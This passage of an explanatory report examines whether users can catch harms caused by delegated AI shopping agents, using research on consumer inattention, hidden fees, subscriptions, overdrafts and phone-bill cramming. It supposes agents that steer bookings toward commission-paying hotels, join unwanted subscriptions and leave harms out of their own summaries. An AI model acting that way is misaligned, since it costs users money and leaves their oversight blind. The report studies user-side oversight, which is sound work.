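# Can users notice when their AI agents harm them? Evidence from consumer inattention, hidden fees and overdrafts

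## Personal agents and the people expected to check them

A delegated agent is an AI system that acts on a person's behalf, such as by buying things, booking travel or sending messages, through accounts the person has connected to it. A chatbot can recommend a hotel, but the user still makes the booking and sees the price and dates before paying. A delegated agent makes the booking itself, quite possibly while the user is asleep. If it makes a mistake, or a seller takes advantage of it, many of the safeguards in these products depend on the user noticing. User-side oversight means relying on the user to notice and correct the agent's errors or misconduct. It can only work as well as people notice things, and there is a good deal of evidence about that, most of it older than AI agents.

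Consumer agents reached a mass market in the autumn of 2026. Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, announced its agent Muse on 8 September, and CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reported that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts within a month and a half. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched its own agents, Dots, on 29 September. On 2 December it extended them from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan, according to Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). A dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user lets it into. Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, was moving away from asking people to approve each action. A 22 October update to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from the following week, an automated check would approve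 safe actions and block risky ones by default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

The errands are mostly domestic. Meta (2026) gives selling a car and lowering a bill as examples, and Muse can negotiate for its user. According to Forlini, OpenAI measures its agents on tasks like booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists. The companies also now suggest handing over more. The help page for an earlier product, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, advises against vague requests such as "Check my email and handle everything." The launch announcement for Dots, OpenAI's *Introducing dots*, describes "always-on agents built to handle everything."

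### When a user can check

A user has three chances to catch a harm: before the agent acts, while it is working, and after it has finished.

The usual check before an agent acts is an approval prompt, which asks the user to allow one particular action. Muse sends one before it emails someone or buys something. OpenAI's earlier agent similarly needed the user's input to check out a shopping cart, according to the *ChatGPT Agent* entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products hosted at MIT. Some products also ask users to approve a whole plan.

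Much of the permission people give is more general than this, though. Muse users can grant it for a task, a service, a transaction or a period of time, as Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) explains, and lower-risk tasks they have already authorised then go ahead without a prompt. Dots users write Custom Rules, and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check that runs before a dot acts. Someone who set a rule on Monday has in a sense approved Thursday's purchase without seeing it. One reason for this design, Meta's executives told Axios, is that people who must approve every small action may start approving by reflex. Anthropic changed its default after its automated check stopped far more dangerous commands in tests than human reviewers did.

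Users can also watch some agents work. Muse uses a browser that its user can see. The earlier ChatGPT agent had a "watch mode", which required the user's oversight during sensitive tasks, and the user could pause or stop the agent at any time. OpenAI told people to stop a task immediately if something seemed suspicious, which is sensible advice for someone watching the screen. But the newer agents exist largely so that users don't have to watch. Muse keeps working after its user closes the app. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), a dot has its own cloud computer and makes progress between conversations.

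That leaves checking afterwards. Muse offers an audit trail of everything it has done and plans to do. A dot returns results for review, and since late October some US subscribers can get updates from their dot by text message. Users also have records that don't come from the agent, chiefly the seller's confirmation email and the bank or card statement. With fewer prompts and little watching, users depend more on checking afterwards. Automated checks do some of this work for them, but look for particular kinds of problems. The one in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. A small purchase that the user didn't want may not fit any of these categories.

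### What noticing requires

For a user to catch a harm, the harm has to leave a trace, meaning anything the user could see. The user then has to look at the trace, recognise it as wrong, and act in time.

Suppose someone asks an agent to reorder water filters. On the checkout page, the seller has already ticked a box that starts a free two-week trial of a delivery club, which then costs $4 a month. The agent mistakes the box for a delivery option and leaves it ticked. The filters arrive promptly. *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose*, published by Tom's Guide on 4 December 2026, says that finding a better deal on an internet bill is very different from signing the user up with a new provider, and this agent has crossed that line.

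The subscription leaves several traces. The seller's confirmation email probably mentions the trial below the order, and the agent's log has an entry for the checkout. A $4 charge appears on the card statement after two weeks and every month after that. The approval prompt may well be no help. If it shows the filters and a total of $23.80, it is accurate, because the trial costs nothing that day, and a user who reads every prompt carefully would still approve it.

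Next, the user has to look. Some people read their card statement line by line, while others glance at the total or let the bank collect the payment automatically. The confirmation email helps only if somebody opens it, and an agent with access to the inbox may have filed it as a routine receipt. Most people wouldn't go through everything in the first week for a box of filters, and a user who did would find no charge on the statement yet.

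It can be hard to recognise the charge as wrong, because the statement might show only an abbreviated company name and the amount, with no mention of filters. People who do their own shopping can treat a charge from an unknown company as suspicious, since they would remember signing up. This rule is less useful when an agent looks for good prices, because it will buy from shops its user has never heard of, and unfamiliar names will become common on the statement. To find the mistake, the user has to compare the charge with what they asked for, perhaps weeks earlier and in words they have since forgotten.

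Finally, the user has to act while it still helps. Cancelling during the trial is free, but someone who cancels after the seventh $4 charge has paid $28 and may not get it back. Muse can pay through Link, a service of the payments company Stripe, with free cover for damaged or lost items, price drops and returns, but Meta's list of what is covered doesn't mention unwanted subscriptions. A user may also notice the $4, understand what happened, and decide that fixing it isn't worth an evening on the seller's website. With other harms, the user has far less time. If an agent emails a private document to the wrong person, noticing an hour later may be too late.

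People miss a harm if they fail at any one of these steps, so the share of harms they catch can be no higher than their success rate at the step they fail most often. The detection rate is the share of harmful events that the affected person notices, and it means little without a stated period. If the filter buyer notices the charge in month seven, the subscription counts as detected within a year but not within the trial. If they notice it and let it continue, it counts as detected but not as stopped. Two studies of the same people could therefore report very different rates if they used different periods, or if only one required the harm to be stopped.

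### Inattention and invisibility

The filter buyer who never opens the statement is inattentive, because the information is available and the buyer fails to take account of it. Suppose instead that an agent books a hotel for $190 when an equally good one down the road cost $160, because the agent's search favoured hotels that pay a commission. The statement shows $190, which is the price the user approved and the hotel charged. Even a very careful user would not notice the harm without repeating the whole search.

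The two cases look the same from outside because both people are content and neither complains, but they need different remedies. A text message the day before the trial ends could help the filter buyer. A reminder to check the card statement would not help the hotel guest, because the statement is correct.

The boundary is not sharp. An agent's log may record the ticked box on line 240 of 300, and it seems harsh to call a person inattentive for not reading that far. A reasonable test is whether someone taking ordinary care, and looking where people usually look, would have found the problem. By that test, a more detailed record does not necessarily make harms more visible. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people try simple tasks with two commercial agents of the time, OpenAI's Operator and Manus. The participants generally completed the tasks and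 were impressed. But the agents produced an overwhelming amount of communication, and they presumed users' trust without first showing that they deserved it. The study looked at usability and did not measure how many errors people caught, but it suggests that an agent can leave a lot of records and still be hard to check.

### Why complaints are a poor measure

Users harmed by an agent complain only after they have got through all the steps above and then decided to write to a company or a regulator, when cancelling and forgetting about it would be easier. This is a problem for counting complaints, which is the obvious way to find out whether agents are harming people.

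Suppose a seller signs up 100,000 people for the $4 club without their really wanting it, and 500 of them complain. Perhaps only those 500 noticed, or perhaps 40,000 noticed and nearly all of them cancelled without complaining. The number of complaints is the same either way, because it leaves out both the people who noticed and kept silent and the people who never noticed. If the card company starts sending an alert for each new subscription, more people will discover the club, and complaints may rise even as the harm falls. Invisible harms generate almost no complaints however common they are, so a market full of small, obvious mistakes will look worse in a complaints file than one full of overpriced hotels.

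To calculate a detection rate, researchers need a count of harms that includes the ones nobody noticed. They can plant errors in an experiment and see who finds them, or use records from an institution that logs every charge whether or not the customer looks.

### What banks and telephone companies can teach

Banks and telephone companies are institutions of that kind. A bank records each fee it takes from each account, and often when the customer logged in and what they did next. A telephone company has the bills. When researchers or regulators get access to such records, they can see both the customers who missed a charge and those who caught it, with real money at stake and over months or years. The charges are also relevant here because they are small, often recurring, and itemised on a statement that arrives after the event. The unwanted delivery club closely resembles cramming, the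 practice of adding unauthorised charges to a customer's telephone bill.

One limit of the comparison is how often people have to check. A bank customer might get a statement once a month, while Anthropic writes that approval prompts leave developers with "dozens or hundreds" of important security decisions to make every day. Programmers are an extreme case, and someone whose agent orders groceries will see far fewer prompts. But an agent that works around the clock can easily take more actions in a week than its user would have taken alone, and the user's time for checking doesn't grow to match. People may therefore be less watchful with agents than the bank and telephone evidence suggests, at least once the novelty has worn off.

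Agents also write their own reports of what they did. Banks and telephone companies do this too, and a telephone company that profits from a bogus charge has little reason to point it out. But a bill has to add up to the amount the customer pays, so the charge must appear on it under some name. An agent's summary is free prose with no total to reconcile, so it can leave out a harm even when the agent is honest. The agent that mistook the trial for a delivery option will report that it ordered the filters with standard delivery, and will leave out the trial because of the same mistake that caused the harm. A log of every click, kept by ordinary software, is better evidence than a summary the model writes, although fewer people will read it.

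The card statement remains an independent record as long as users read it themselves, but fewer may do so in future. In October 2026, OpenAI began giving free-plan users in the US access to an existing ChatGPT feature that connects to their financial accounts and helps them understand their spending. Someone who relies on it to review their card statement is relying on one AI system to catch another's mistakes, possibly one from the same company.

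## Why people do not check, and why sellers can profit from it

Most of the checks open to an agent's user are ones that people already skip when they shop for themselves. Economists have been measuring this for about twenty years, mainly by watching what shoppers do when a price comes in two parts and one part takes some effort to see. Their standard model fits on one line. A buyer who faces a visible price p and a less visible charge t behaves as if the total were

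p + m·t

where m, the attention parameter, usually lies between 0 and 1. At m = 1 the buyer takes the whole charge into account, and at m = 0 the buyer ignores it. Suppose a $40 concert ticket carries a $6 booking fee. A buyer with m = 0.5 decides as if the ticket cost $43, and then pays $46.

Researchers can't observe m directly, so they infer it from sales. They measure how much sales fall when the less visible charge rises by a dollar, then divide that by how much sales fall when the visible price rises by a dollar. If the first drop is a quarter of the second, m is 0.25.

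### How much people overlook

American shops usually leave sales tax off the shelf price and add it at the till. In *Salience and Taxation*, Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009) tested whether shoppers take this tax into account. For three weeks in early 2006, they added a tag under the shelf price of about 750 cosmetics, hair accessories and deodorants in a Californian supermarket, showing the total with the 7.375% tax. Prices did not change, but sales fell by about 7.6% compared with similar products and other stores. Based on how shoppers responded to ordinary price changes, a real 7.375% price rise would have cut sales by about 11.7%. The tags should have had that full effect if shoppers had been ignoring the tax completely. They had about 65% of it, which implies that shoppers had been responding to the tax as if it were about 35% of its real size (m = 0.35).

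In a survey, the median shopper knew the tax status of seven out of eight products. Shoppers knew that deodorant was taxable but still chose by the pre-tax price on the shelf. Economists call this an effect of salience, meaning how strongly a piece of information draws attention at the moment of decision. Similarly, a user may know that agents make mistakes but not think of it when checking the log would have helped.

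The 0.35 is a rough figure. A shelf covered in new tags may have put shoppers off for reasons other than the tax, so Chetty and colleagues also looked at three decades of beer sales. American states tax beer twice, through an excise included in the shelf price and a sales tax added at the till. A 1% price increase from the excise cut beer drinking by about 0.9%, while the same increase from the sales tax cut it by 0.2% or less. The beer data support the supermarket result but are too noisy to estimate m precisely.

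*Attention Variation and Welfare* (Taubinsky and Rees-Jones, 2018) gives a firmer estimate, from an online shopping experiment with 2,998 Americans. Participants stated the highest pre-tax price at which they would buy each of twenty household products. Depending on their group, they first faced no sales tax, their own city's tax or triple that tax. Then everyone repeated the task with no tax. Some participants received $20 and had one of their decisions carried out, so careless answers could cost them money. On average, people reacted to the ordinary tax as if it were a quarter of its real size. With a 7.3% tax, someone who would pay $10 for a tax-free product should accept a pre-tax price of about $9.32, but at that level of attention they would accept about $9.82.

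With the triple tax, m rose to about 0.48. People also paid less attention to the tax on products they valued at under $5. Attention therefore rises with the money at stake, but not enough to stop the overlooked amount from growing. On a product with a $10 tag, the ordinary tax is 73 cents, and the average participant overlooked about 55 cents of it. The triple tax is $2.19, and the average participant overlooked about $1.14. A seller who tripled a hidden charge would get about twice as much past customers, even though they would be more attentive. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones caution that a tripled tax is unusual, and the surprise may have made people more attentive than they would be once they were used to it. People may also need time to adjust, in which case attention would keep rising.

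An average m of 0.25 could mean that everybody counts a quarter of the tax, or that a quarter of people count all of it and the rest count none. The second is probably closer to the truth, because attention in the experiment varied a lot from person to person. In a later experiment, *Rules of Thumb and Attention Elasticities* (Morrison and Taubinsky, 2019) found that some people consistently overreacted to sales tax (an m above 1). Both underreaction and overreaction shrank when the stakes were higher, which is consistent with people using a rule of thumb for small sums and doing the arithmetic for larger ones.

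*Behavioral Inattention* (Gabaix, 2017) collected estimates of m from many such settings, and their average was 0.44. Used-car buyers look mostly at the first digit of the mileage and take in about 69% of the rest. One study found that car buyers count 76% of future fuel costs, though another could not rule out that they count all of them. Attention tended to be higher where the less visible part was large compared with the price.

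The 0.44 figure describes how far people's choices shift on average, not how often they detect a charge. A shopper who vaguely allows for "some tax" has a positive m without having noticed any particular charge. The charges in these studies were also lawful and predictable, and most recurred. An unwanted delivery club that an agent joined by accident is none of those things, so attention to it could easily be lower.

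### When checking is not worth the trouble

Failing to check is often a reasonable decision. Suppose an agent has bought something, and comparing the purchase with the original request takes two minutes. For someone who values their time at $20 an hour, this costs $0.67. Suppose also that 1% of purchases are wrong, that a wrong purchase loses $30, and that the check catches 40% of errors. The check is then worth

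0.01 × $30 × 0.4 = $0.12

and the user would be spending 67 cents to save 12.

With the other numbers unchanged, checking is worthwhile if the possible loss is above about $167, if more than one purchase in eighteen is wrong, or if the check takes less than about 22 seconds. So it makes sense to check the flights but not the water filters. The calculation overstates the benefit of checking in one respect, because it assumes that a user who finds an error gets the whole $30 back without spending any more time or money. Twenty minutes on a returns page would take up $6.67 worth of the user's time.

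Checking in batches may help. If the agent makes 40 purchases a month and the user can review them all in ten minutes, the session costs $3.33 of the user's time and, at the same 40% catch rate, saves $4.80. But people reading a list quickly will probably catch less. At a 25% catch rate, the session saves $3.00, so it is no longer worth doing.

A better agent makes checking less worthwhile. If the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the two-minute check is worth about a cent, and the loss has to exceed $1,667 to justify it. As a result, improving an agent can increase the number of uncorrected errors. If an agent gets 6% of $30 purchases wrong, checking is barely worthwhile, so over 1,000 purchases a sensible user catches 24 of the 60 errors and leaves 36 uncorrected. If the error rate then falls to 5%, checking is no longer worthwhile, so the user stops and all 50 errors go uncorrected. The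 user is still slightly better off, having saved over 33 hours of checking, but anyone who relied on users to report problems would hear of none.

All of this assumes that the user knows the error rate, and the obvious way to learn it is to check. Gabaix describes a model by the economist Joshua Schwartzstein in which people ignore information they expect to be useless, so they never find out that it was useful. A user who stopped reading the log in March, when the agent was doing well, has no way of knowing that an update in June made it worse. They could find out by checking a few purchases at random, and the 12 cents does not include this benefit.

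The calculation also treats the 1% as fixed. That is reasonable for honest mistakes, but a seller chooses its own fees and can choose ones that aren't worth two minutes of anyone's time to check.

### How hidden fees survive competition

A shrouded fee is a charge that a seller makes hard to notice when customers are choosing what to buy. Such fees would not last if all buyers were fully rational. Buyers would assume the worst about any undisclosed price, so sellers with moderate fees would do better to publish them, and soon only sellers with the worst fees would have a reason to hide them. Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, worked out what happens if some buyers never think about the fee. Such buyers seem to be common. Gabaix and Laibson cite a finding that only 3% of printer owners claimed to have known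 the cost of printing when they bought the machine, even though the ink could cost ten times as much as the printer over the printer's life.

Their main example, with slightly different numbers, is a hotel that spends $100 to supply a night's stay. It charges $20 for parking, which costs it nothing to provide. Half the guests don't think about parking when they book, and end up paying the $20. The other half know about the charge and park down the road, which takes money and effort worth $5. The hotel collects an average of $10 per guest in parking fees, so competition pushes its advertised price down to $90, where it just breaks even. The inattentive guests pay $110 in total, while the total for the attentive ones is $95, including the $5 for parking elsewhere.

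Now an honest hotel opens next door, at $100 with free parking. Inattentive guests compare that with $90 and attentive guests compare it with $95, so both groups choose the old hotel. The honest hotel then puts up a billboard explaining the parking trick. Inattentive guests who read it still book the old hotel's $90 room, but now they park down the road. Each of them saves $15, and the honest hotel gains no guests. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing, because teaching customers to notice a rival's fee also teaches them to take advantage of the rival's low price.

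The extra $10 that the old hotel collects from each inattentive guest pays for the discount that attentive guests get, so a regulator looking for excess profits would find none there either. The hotel still has reason to keep the fee, because it would lose its customers if it dropped it. Where competition is weaker, hotels can keep some of the fee as profit.

This outcome requires enough guests to miss the fee. If a is the share who miss it, the advertised price is 100 − 20a dollars and attentive guests pay 105 − 20a dollars, which is below $100 only if a is more than 25%. If only 20% missed the fee, attentive guests would pay $101 at the old hotel, so the honest hotel could win them over and the billboard would be worth its cost. The model also assumes that the old hotel can't recognise attentive guests and turn them away, and that something limits its parking fee.

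Guests must also be able to avoid the fee for less than $20. If the fee is compulsory, every guest pays it, competition pushes the advertised price down to $80, and everyone pays $100 in total, so nobody subsidises anybody else. People still make bad decisions, because someone who values the room at $90 will book it at $80 and pay $100.

### Two tests with real money

StubHub, an American ticket resale site, charges a compulsory fee of this sort. From January 2014 it included the fee, about 15%, in the first price visitors saw. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) analyses an experiment that StubHub ran on several million people for about ten days in August 2015. Half of the site's US visitors continued to see full prices, while the other half saw prices without the fee until the checkout page.

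Visitors who saw the fee late spent about 21% more than those who saw it early. They were 14% more likely to buy, and those who bought spent about 5% more, partly because they chose seats nearer the stage. Showing the fee late made every seat look cheaper at first, and the difference in dollars was larger for the better seats.

All of these buyers saw the correct total before they paid. At the final step, the late-fee group was 45% less likely to go ahead than the group shown the full price from the start. But so many more people in the late-fee group reached that step that StubHub still made more money. Fewer than a quarter of them went back to look for a cheaper seat. This is a problem for approval prompts, which also tend to show an accurate total at the end. By then the user is comparing the purchase with having nothing, when they might have preferred another option.

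Experience helped only a little. Late fees still raised spending by 15% among people who had recently visited the site at least ten times. StubHub switched the whole site to late fees on 1 September, and over the next three months, buyers who had already encountered them spent as much as buyers who had not. Blake and colleagues also found no sign that late fees drove customers away. An earlier experiment on 99 football matches in 2012 gave similar results. Sales were about 12% lower where the fee was visible from the start, though this estimate was less certain. In August 2024 the attorney general of Washington, D.C., sued StubHub, alleging that it used hidden fees to mislead consumers, according to Deceptive Design, a website about manipulative interfaces.

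The StubHub buyers had to overlook a charge only once, but a subscriber can overlook the same charge every month. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) uses card replacements to study how often this happens. When a payment card expires or goes missing, the customer usually has to enter the new card's details to keep a subscription going. A person who does nothing that month loses the subscription, instead of keeping it as in other months. If people were reviewing their subscriptions all along, a new card should make little difference to whether they keep them.

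Einav and colleagues followed customers of ten big American subscription services, including entertainment, home security and newspapers. In an ordinary month, a service lost about 2% of its original subscribers. Around a card replacement, it lost about 8% a month for two months. One service had lost hardly any subscribers for a long time, then lost more than 30% of them when their cards changed.

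They then estimated how likely a subscriber was to make an active decision in a given month. The average across the ten services was 18%, or about once every five or six months. For the service with the lowest probability, it was under 5%, or less than once in 20 months. (These are monthly probabilities of thinking about the subscription at all, so they are not comparable with m.) Inattention raised the services' revenue by an average of 87% over what fully attentive customers would have paid, with a range from 14% to 230%. At the top of the range, customers stayed for an average of 14 months when they would otherwise have left after four.

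Some of these people may have remembered the subscription but found cancelling too much trouble. The card data can't separate the two explanations, and a model based only on the trouble of cancelling gives an even larger revenue gain, about 120%. Einav and colleagues think inattention matters more, but describe their evidence as circumstantial. They also take the initial subscribers as given. Some people avoid automatic renewal because they know they will forget to cancel, so a service that renews automatically may sign up fewer customers.

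Customers who had ever used their card for a cash advance were less attentive than the others, and the services gained more from them. A cash advance is an expensive way to borrow, and taking one is a rough sign of low financial sophistication. Einav and colleagues also estimated that making customers choose every six months whether to keep the service would remove a little under half of the extra revenue from inattention.

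### When an agent does the shopping

None of these studies involved AI agents, so applying them to agents takes some guesswork. The optimistic case is that an agent can read every fee. Gabaix and Laibson remarked in 2006 that a traveller could compare the room prices of nearby four-star hotels on a site like Orbitz, but not what the hotels charged for extras. An agent can open each hotel's terms, add the parking, and rank the hotels by the total. On StubHub, it could take thirty tickets to the checkout page, whereas most people gave up after one. It could also ask its user every month about each subscription. Some companies already find and cancel unwanted subscriptions, though Einav and colleagues point out that they charge a subscription fee for this.

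An agent's provider also has a motive to help users, because it can charge for the help whichever hotel they choose. The honest hotel had no such motive, because the guests it educated took what they had learned to a competitor.

To get an idea of how this would affect prices, suppose that in the hotel example, people with agents can avoid the $20 parking fee with 10 cents' worth of effort instead of $5 worth.

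| Share of guests who miss the fee | Advertised price | Inattentive guests pay | Attentive guests pay, if avoiding the fee costs $5 | Attentive guests pay, if avoiding the fee costs $0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $90 | $110 | $95 | $90.10 |
| 25% | $95 | $115 | $100 | $95.10 |
| 10% | $98 | $118 | $103 | $98.10 |

As more guests use agents, fewer miss the fee, and it brings in less money. When 10% miss it, the hotel collects an average of $2 per guest, compared with $10 before. But agents also make the fee cheap to avoid, so their users would rather pay $98.10 at the hotel with the fee than $100 at the honest one. If avoiding the fee still cost $5, the honest hotel would already win the attentive guests, and the fee would disappear. At the lower cost, the honest hotel in this example attracts nobody until fewer than one guest in 200 misses the fee. Agents would protect their users,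 but guests without agents would pay $118, more than they paid when half of all guests were inattentive.

This could change if hotels learn to recognise agents, which is probably easier than recognising a guest who plans to park down the road. Competing hotels would then quote $100 to agents and $80 plus parking to everyone else, and both groups would pay $100. With less competition, hotels could keep what inattentive guests pay.

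There is good reason to be less optimistic about the agents themselves, because sellers adapt. Blake and colleagues point to research by the economists Glenn Ellison and Sara Fisher Ellison, who found that online firms deliberately make prices harder to compare to reduce competition. Sellers who face agents will presumably look for pages that agents misread, like the pre-ticked box that the water-filter agent took for a delivery option. Sellers have a strong incentive to find such layouts, because a popular agent that misses a box may miss it for all of its users, while a tired shopper who misses it is only one customer.

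The agent's provider may also gain when users don't check, most simply through the subscription to the agent itself. At the average level of attention Einav and colleagues estimated, someone who stops using a $20-a-month agent would pay around $100 before giving the subscription any thought. An agent that helps people cancel unused subscriptions ought to mention its own subscription too, but its provider has a reason to prefer that it doesn't.

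Commissions would let a provider gain more from users' inattention. Suppose an agent costs $20 a month to run. Its provider can earn another $10 a month in commissions from each user who accepts whatever the agent books, by choosing hotels that cost the user $10 a month more. Half of the users accept. The others compare prices themselves, which takes effort worth $2 a month to them. Competition brings the subscription down to $15. The trusting users then pay $25 a month in all, while the total for the careful ones is $17, including their effort. An honest provider that charges $20 and takes no commissions attracts neither group. If it advertises what its rival is doing, users learn to buy the rival's cheaper agent and check the hotels themselves.

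This works like the parking fee, with the agent's provider in place of the hotel. If comparing hotels took so much work that nobody did it, competition would push the subscription down to $10, and users would still pay $20 in total. They would also stay in hotels they would not have chosen.

Who pays the provider largely determines which of these cases occurs. A provider that earns its money from subscriptions wants its agent to catch every fee except the subscription fee itself. A provider has much less reason to want this if it takes a share of what the agent spends, and its users will find it hard to tell the difference from the bookings alone.

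## What customers missed in bank accounts and phone bills

An overdraft happens when someone spends more than their bank account holds. In the 2000s, American banks usually let the payment through and charged $20 to $35 for it, so a $4 coffee could cost $39. The fee appeared on the statement, and many banks also sent a notice within a few days. Customers could check their balance before spending, but they still paid an estimated $35 billion a year in overdraft fees. Stango and Zinman (2011), in *Limited and Varying Consumer Attention*, point out that this was more than Americans spent on fresh fruit.

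### A questionnaire that worked as a reminder

Stango and Zinman studied how much inattention contributed to overdrafts, using records from a market research firm whose panel members had given it access to their bank accounts. The records showed every payment and fee for 7,448 people between February 2006 and December 2008. About half of them paid at least one overdraft fee in that time. When the firm asked some of them why they had overdrawn, 60% said they thought there was enough money in the account.

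The firm also invited its members to fill in online questionnaires about household finance, and those who did were entered in a prize draw. It sent out 21 questionnaires between 2004 and 2008. Six included questions about overdrafts, such as whether overdraft fees made people unhappy with their bank. In five of the six, these made up no more than 5% of the questions, of which there were typically about 60. None of the six gave people information about what their own bank charged or how much money they had left.

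People who overdrew in some months but not others had about a 30% chance of paying an overdraft fee in a given month. That chance was 3.7 percentage points lower in a month when they took an overdraft questionnaire. This estimate is a little uncertain, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time. The evidence that the effect built up over repeated questionnaires is stronger. Each questionnaire taken in the past two years lowered a person's monthly chance of paying a fee by 1.7 points, so someone who had taken three was about 5 points, or 17%, less likely to pay one.

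People choose whether to take questionnaires, which could have distorted the comparison, because someone getting their finances in order might both answer more questionnaires and watch their balance more closely. Stango and Zinman therefore compared each person with themselves over time, and compared overdraft questionnaires with the firm's other ones. The invitations did not reveal the topic, so nobody could choose a questionnaire because it was about overdrafts. People who took a lot of questionnaires tended to overdraw more, so ignoring this would have made the effect look smaller. Stango and Zinman also checked questions about car loans, gift cards and contactless cards, and found no effect on overdrafts. Questions about controlling spending, checking balances or other bank fees did seem to reduce overdrafts over time, presumably because they also reminded people of their account.

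The records show that people avoided the fees by making fewer payments. They made about 4% fewer for each overdraft questionnaire they had taken, with clear falls in debit card purchases and automatic payments. It is hard to know what the balance will be when either of these goes through. People did not keep more money in their accounts, and their balances fell below $100 as often as before. Cancelling an automatic payment takes one phone call and keeps working after the person stops thinking about overdrafts, while using a debit card less takes a new decision each time.

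Stango and Zinman tried versions of their model in which the effect lasted one year, two years or forever. Two years fitted best, which gives a rough idea of how long the attention lasted but doesn't measure when it ended. A questionnaire almost entirely about overdrafts had a much larger lasting effect than those that only mentioned overdrafts in passing.

The reminder reduced the chance of paying a fee that month only modestly, from 30% to about 26%. The study found no clear effect on the number of fees or their total cost, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a large one. The panel was also better educated and better off than average. Within it, the reminder's effect on the chance of paying a fee was clearest among people with less education, lower incomes or less confidence in their financial knowledge, but most of the differences between groups could be due to chance.

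### Half-price overdrafts in Turkey

A reminder can also make people spend more, depending on what it reminds them of. Yapi Kredi, one of Turkey's largest banks, gave many of its customers an arranged overdraft, meaning one with a limit the bank had agreed to beforehand. It charged 60% annual interest, considerably more than a typical credit card. Turkish banks' websites and cash machines highlighted the amount a customer could withdraw, including the overdraft, so borrowed money looked much like the customer's own. To find the interest rate, customers had to click through several screens or contact the bank.

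In *Unshrouding*, Alan, Cemalcilar and colleagues ran an experiment with the bank on 108,000 customers who had not overdrawn in the previous few months. Between September and December 2012, the bank randomly assigned them to receive different text messages. Some messages promoted the overdraft without mentioning its price. Others offered 50% off the interest, sometimes along with a discount for using a debit card or paying bills automatically. Still others promoted only debit cards or automatic bill payment.

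Customers offered overdrafts at half price were 1.2 percentage points less likely to overdraw than customers whose messages mentioned overdrafts without the price, from a base of 31%. If customers had understood the price, the discount should have led them to overdraw more, or at least no less. Messages that mentioned overdrafts without the price raised the chance of overdrawing by about 0.9 points, compared with messages that did not mention overdrafts. Together, these results suggest that customers offered the discount overdrew about as often as those whose messages did not mention overdrafts.

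Alan and colleagues think customers tended to underestimate the cost of an overdraft or didn't have it in mind, and that the discount reminded them of it, while the other message reminded them only that they could borrow. The results for the combined offers fit this explanation. The overdraft discount alone reduced overdrafts by 0.7 points, which could be chance, but the reduction was 1.4 points when the message also offered a discount on automatic bill payment and 1.7 points when it offered one on debit card purchases. Those payments cause people to overdraw, so mentioning them may have reminded customers when to be careful. The experiment also helps explain why banks say so little about overdraft prices. As in the parking example, a bank that advertises its fee can lose business, even when it is lowering the fee.

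Both effects faded soon after the messages stopped, and faster than the effect of the American questionnaires. The result may not hold for every kind of borrowing. Alan and colleagues note that studies in Brazil and Mexico found little effect from messages that highlighted the price of expensive credit cards. Interest is the main price of a credit card, so cardholders may already have been thinking about it, whereas an overdraft is an extra on an account that the bank advertises as free.

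For people who rely on a company's messages, what the messages draw attention to matters more than how many they get. Weekly texts about their available overdraft could leave a bank's customers less careful than no texts at all.

### Overdrawing on purpose

An overdraft fee does not prove that a customer was inattentive, because some people overdraw deliberately. Suppose someone needs $20 of petrol to get to work, has an empty account and has no cheaper way to borrow. Paying a $34 fee makes sense if the petrol is worth at least $54 to them. In the panel's main overdraft questionnaire, a substantial share of people said they would pay a $35 fee even for a very small purchase. Of the customers who paid a fee in one month, 54% paid another the next month. This could be because they were using the overdraft as a regular loan, or because they were regularly short of money and not keeping track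 of it.

Other evidence suggests that many of the fees were mistakes. Stango and Zinman studied customers who had both a bank account and a credit card, and found that more than half of their overdraft fees were avoidable, meaning that the card or another account had enough available throughout the month to cover the overdraft. Someone who pays $35 to borrow $20 for a few days, when a credit card would have cost pennies, has probably not decided that the overdraft is worth it. And the questionnaires didn't offer a cheaper loan, so the people who stopped overdrawing after answering one had presumably not been relying on overdrafts.

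These studies show that some people behaved differently once something drew their attention to the cost of overdrafts. They can't show how many overdrafts people failed to notice, or whether people were better off for paying more attention. Stango and Zinman point out that their data would not reveal whether people neglected something else in the meantime.

### Charges that nobody agreed to

Customers may overdraw a bank account deliberately to borrow money, but victims of cramming, the practice of adding unauthorized charges to phone bills, never wanted what they were paying for. In the 1990s, American telephone companies opened their bills to outside sellers, so that people could buy things with a telephone number as they would with a credit card. *Empowering Consumers to Prevent and Detect Billing for Unauthorized Charges (“Cramming”)* (2012), an order from the Federal Communications Commission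 (FCC), which regulates US telephone companies, explains that a seller could take a number from a public directory and submit it with an amount, usually through an intermediary. The telephone company generally did not ask for proof that the customer had agreed, and it added the charge to the total on the customer's bill.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Unauthorized Charges on Telephone Bills* (2011) reported that landline bills carried about 300 million charges from outside sellers each year, worth more than $2 billion. Some were legitimate, such as charges for satellite television. But the committee's staff spoke to more than 500 people and business owners with outside charges on their bills, and none said they had authorised them. Verizon told the committee that it earned between $1 and $2 for each charge it placed.

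Inc21, a company in San Francisco, took more than $37 million this way between 2004 and 2009. It sold online business listings, search advertising and internet fax services, mainly to small businesses. Its call centres were supposed to record each customer agreeing to buy, but often faked these recordings, for instance by splicing in a "yes" from elsewhere. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, sued the company and won. The judge's ruling, Alsup (2010), in *Federal Trade Commission v. Inc21.com Corporation et al*, contains some of the best evidence on how many people notice a charge they never agreed to.

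### One victim in twenty

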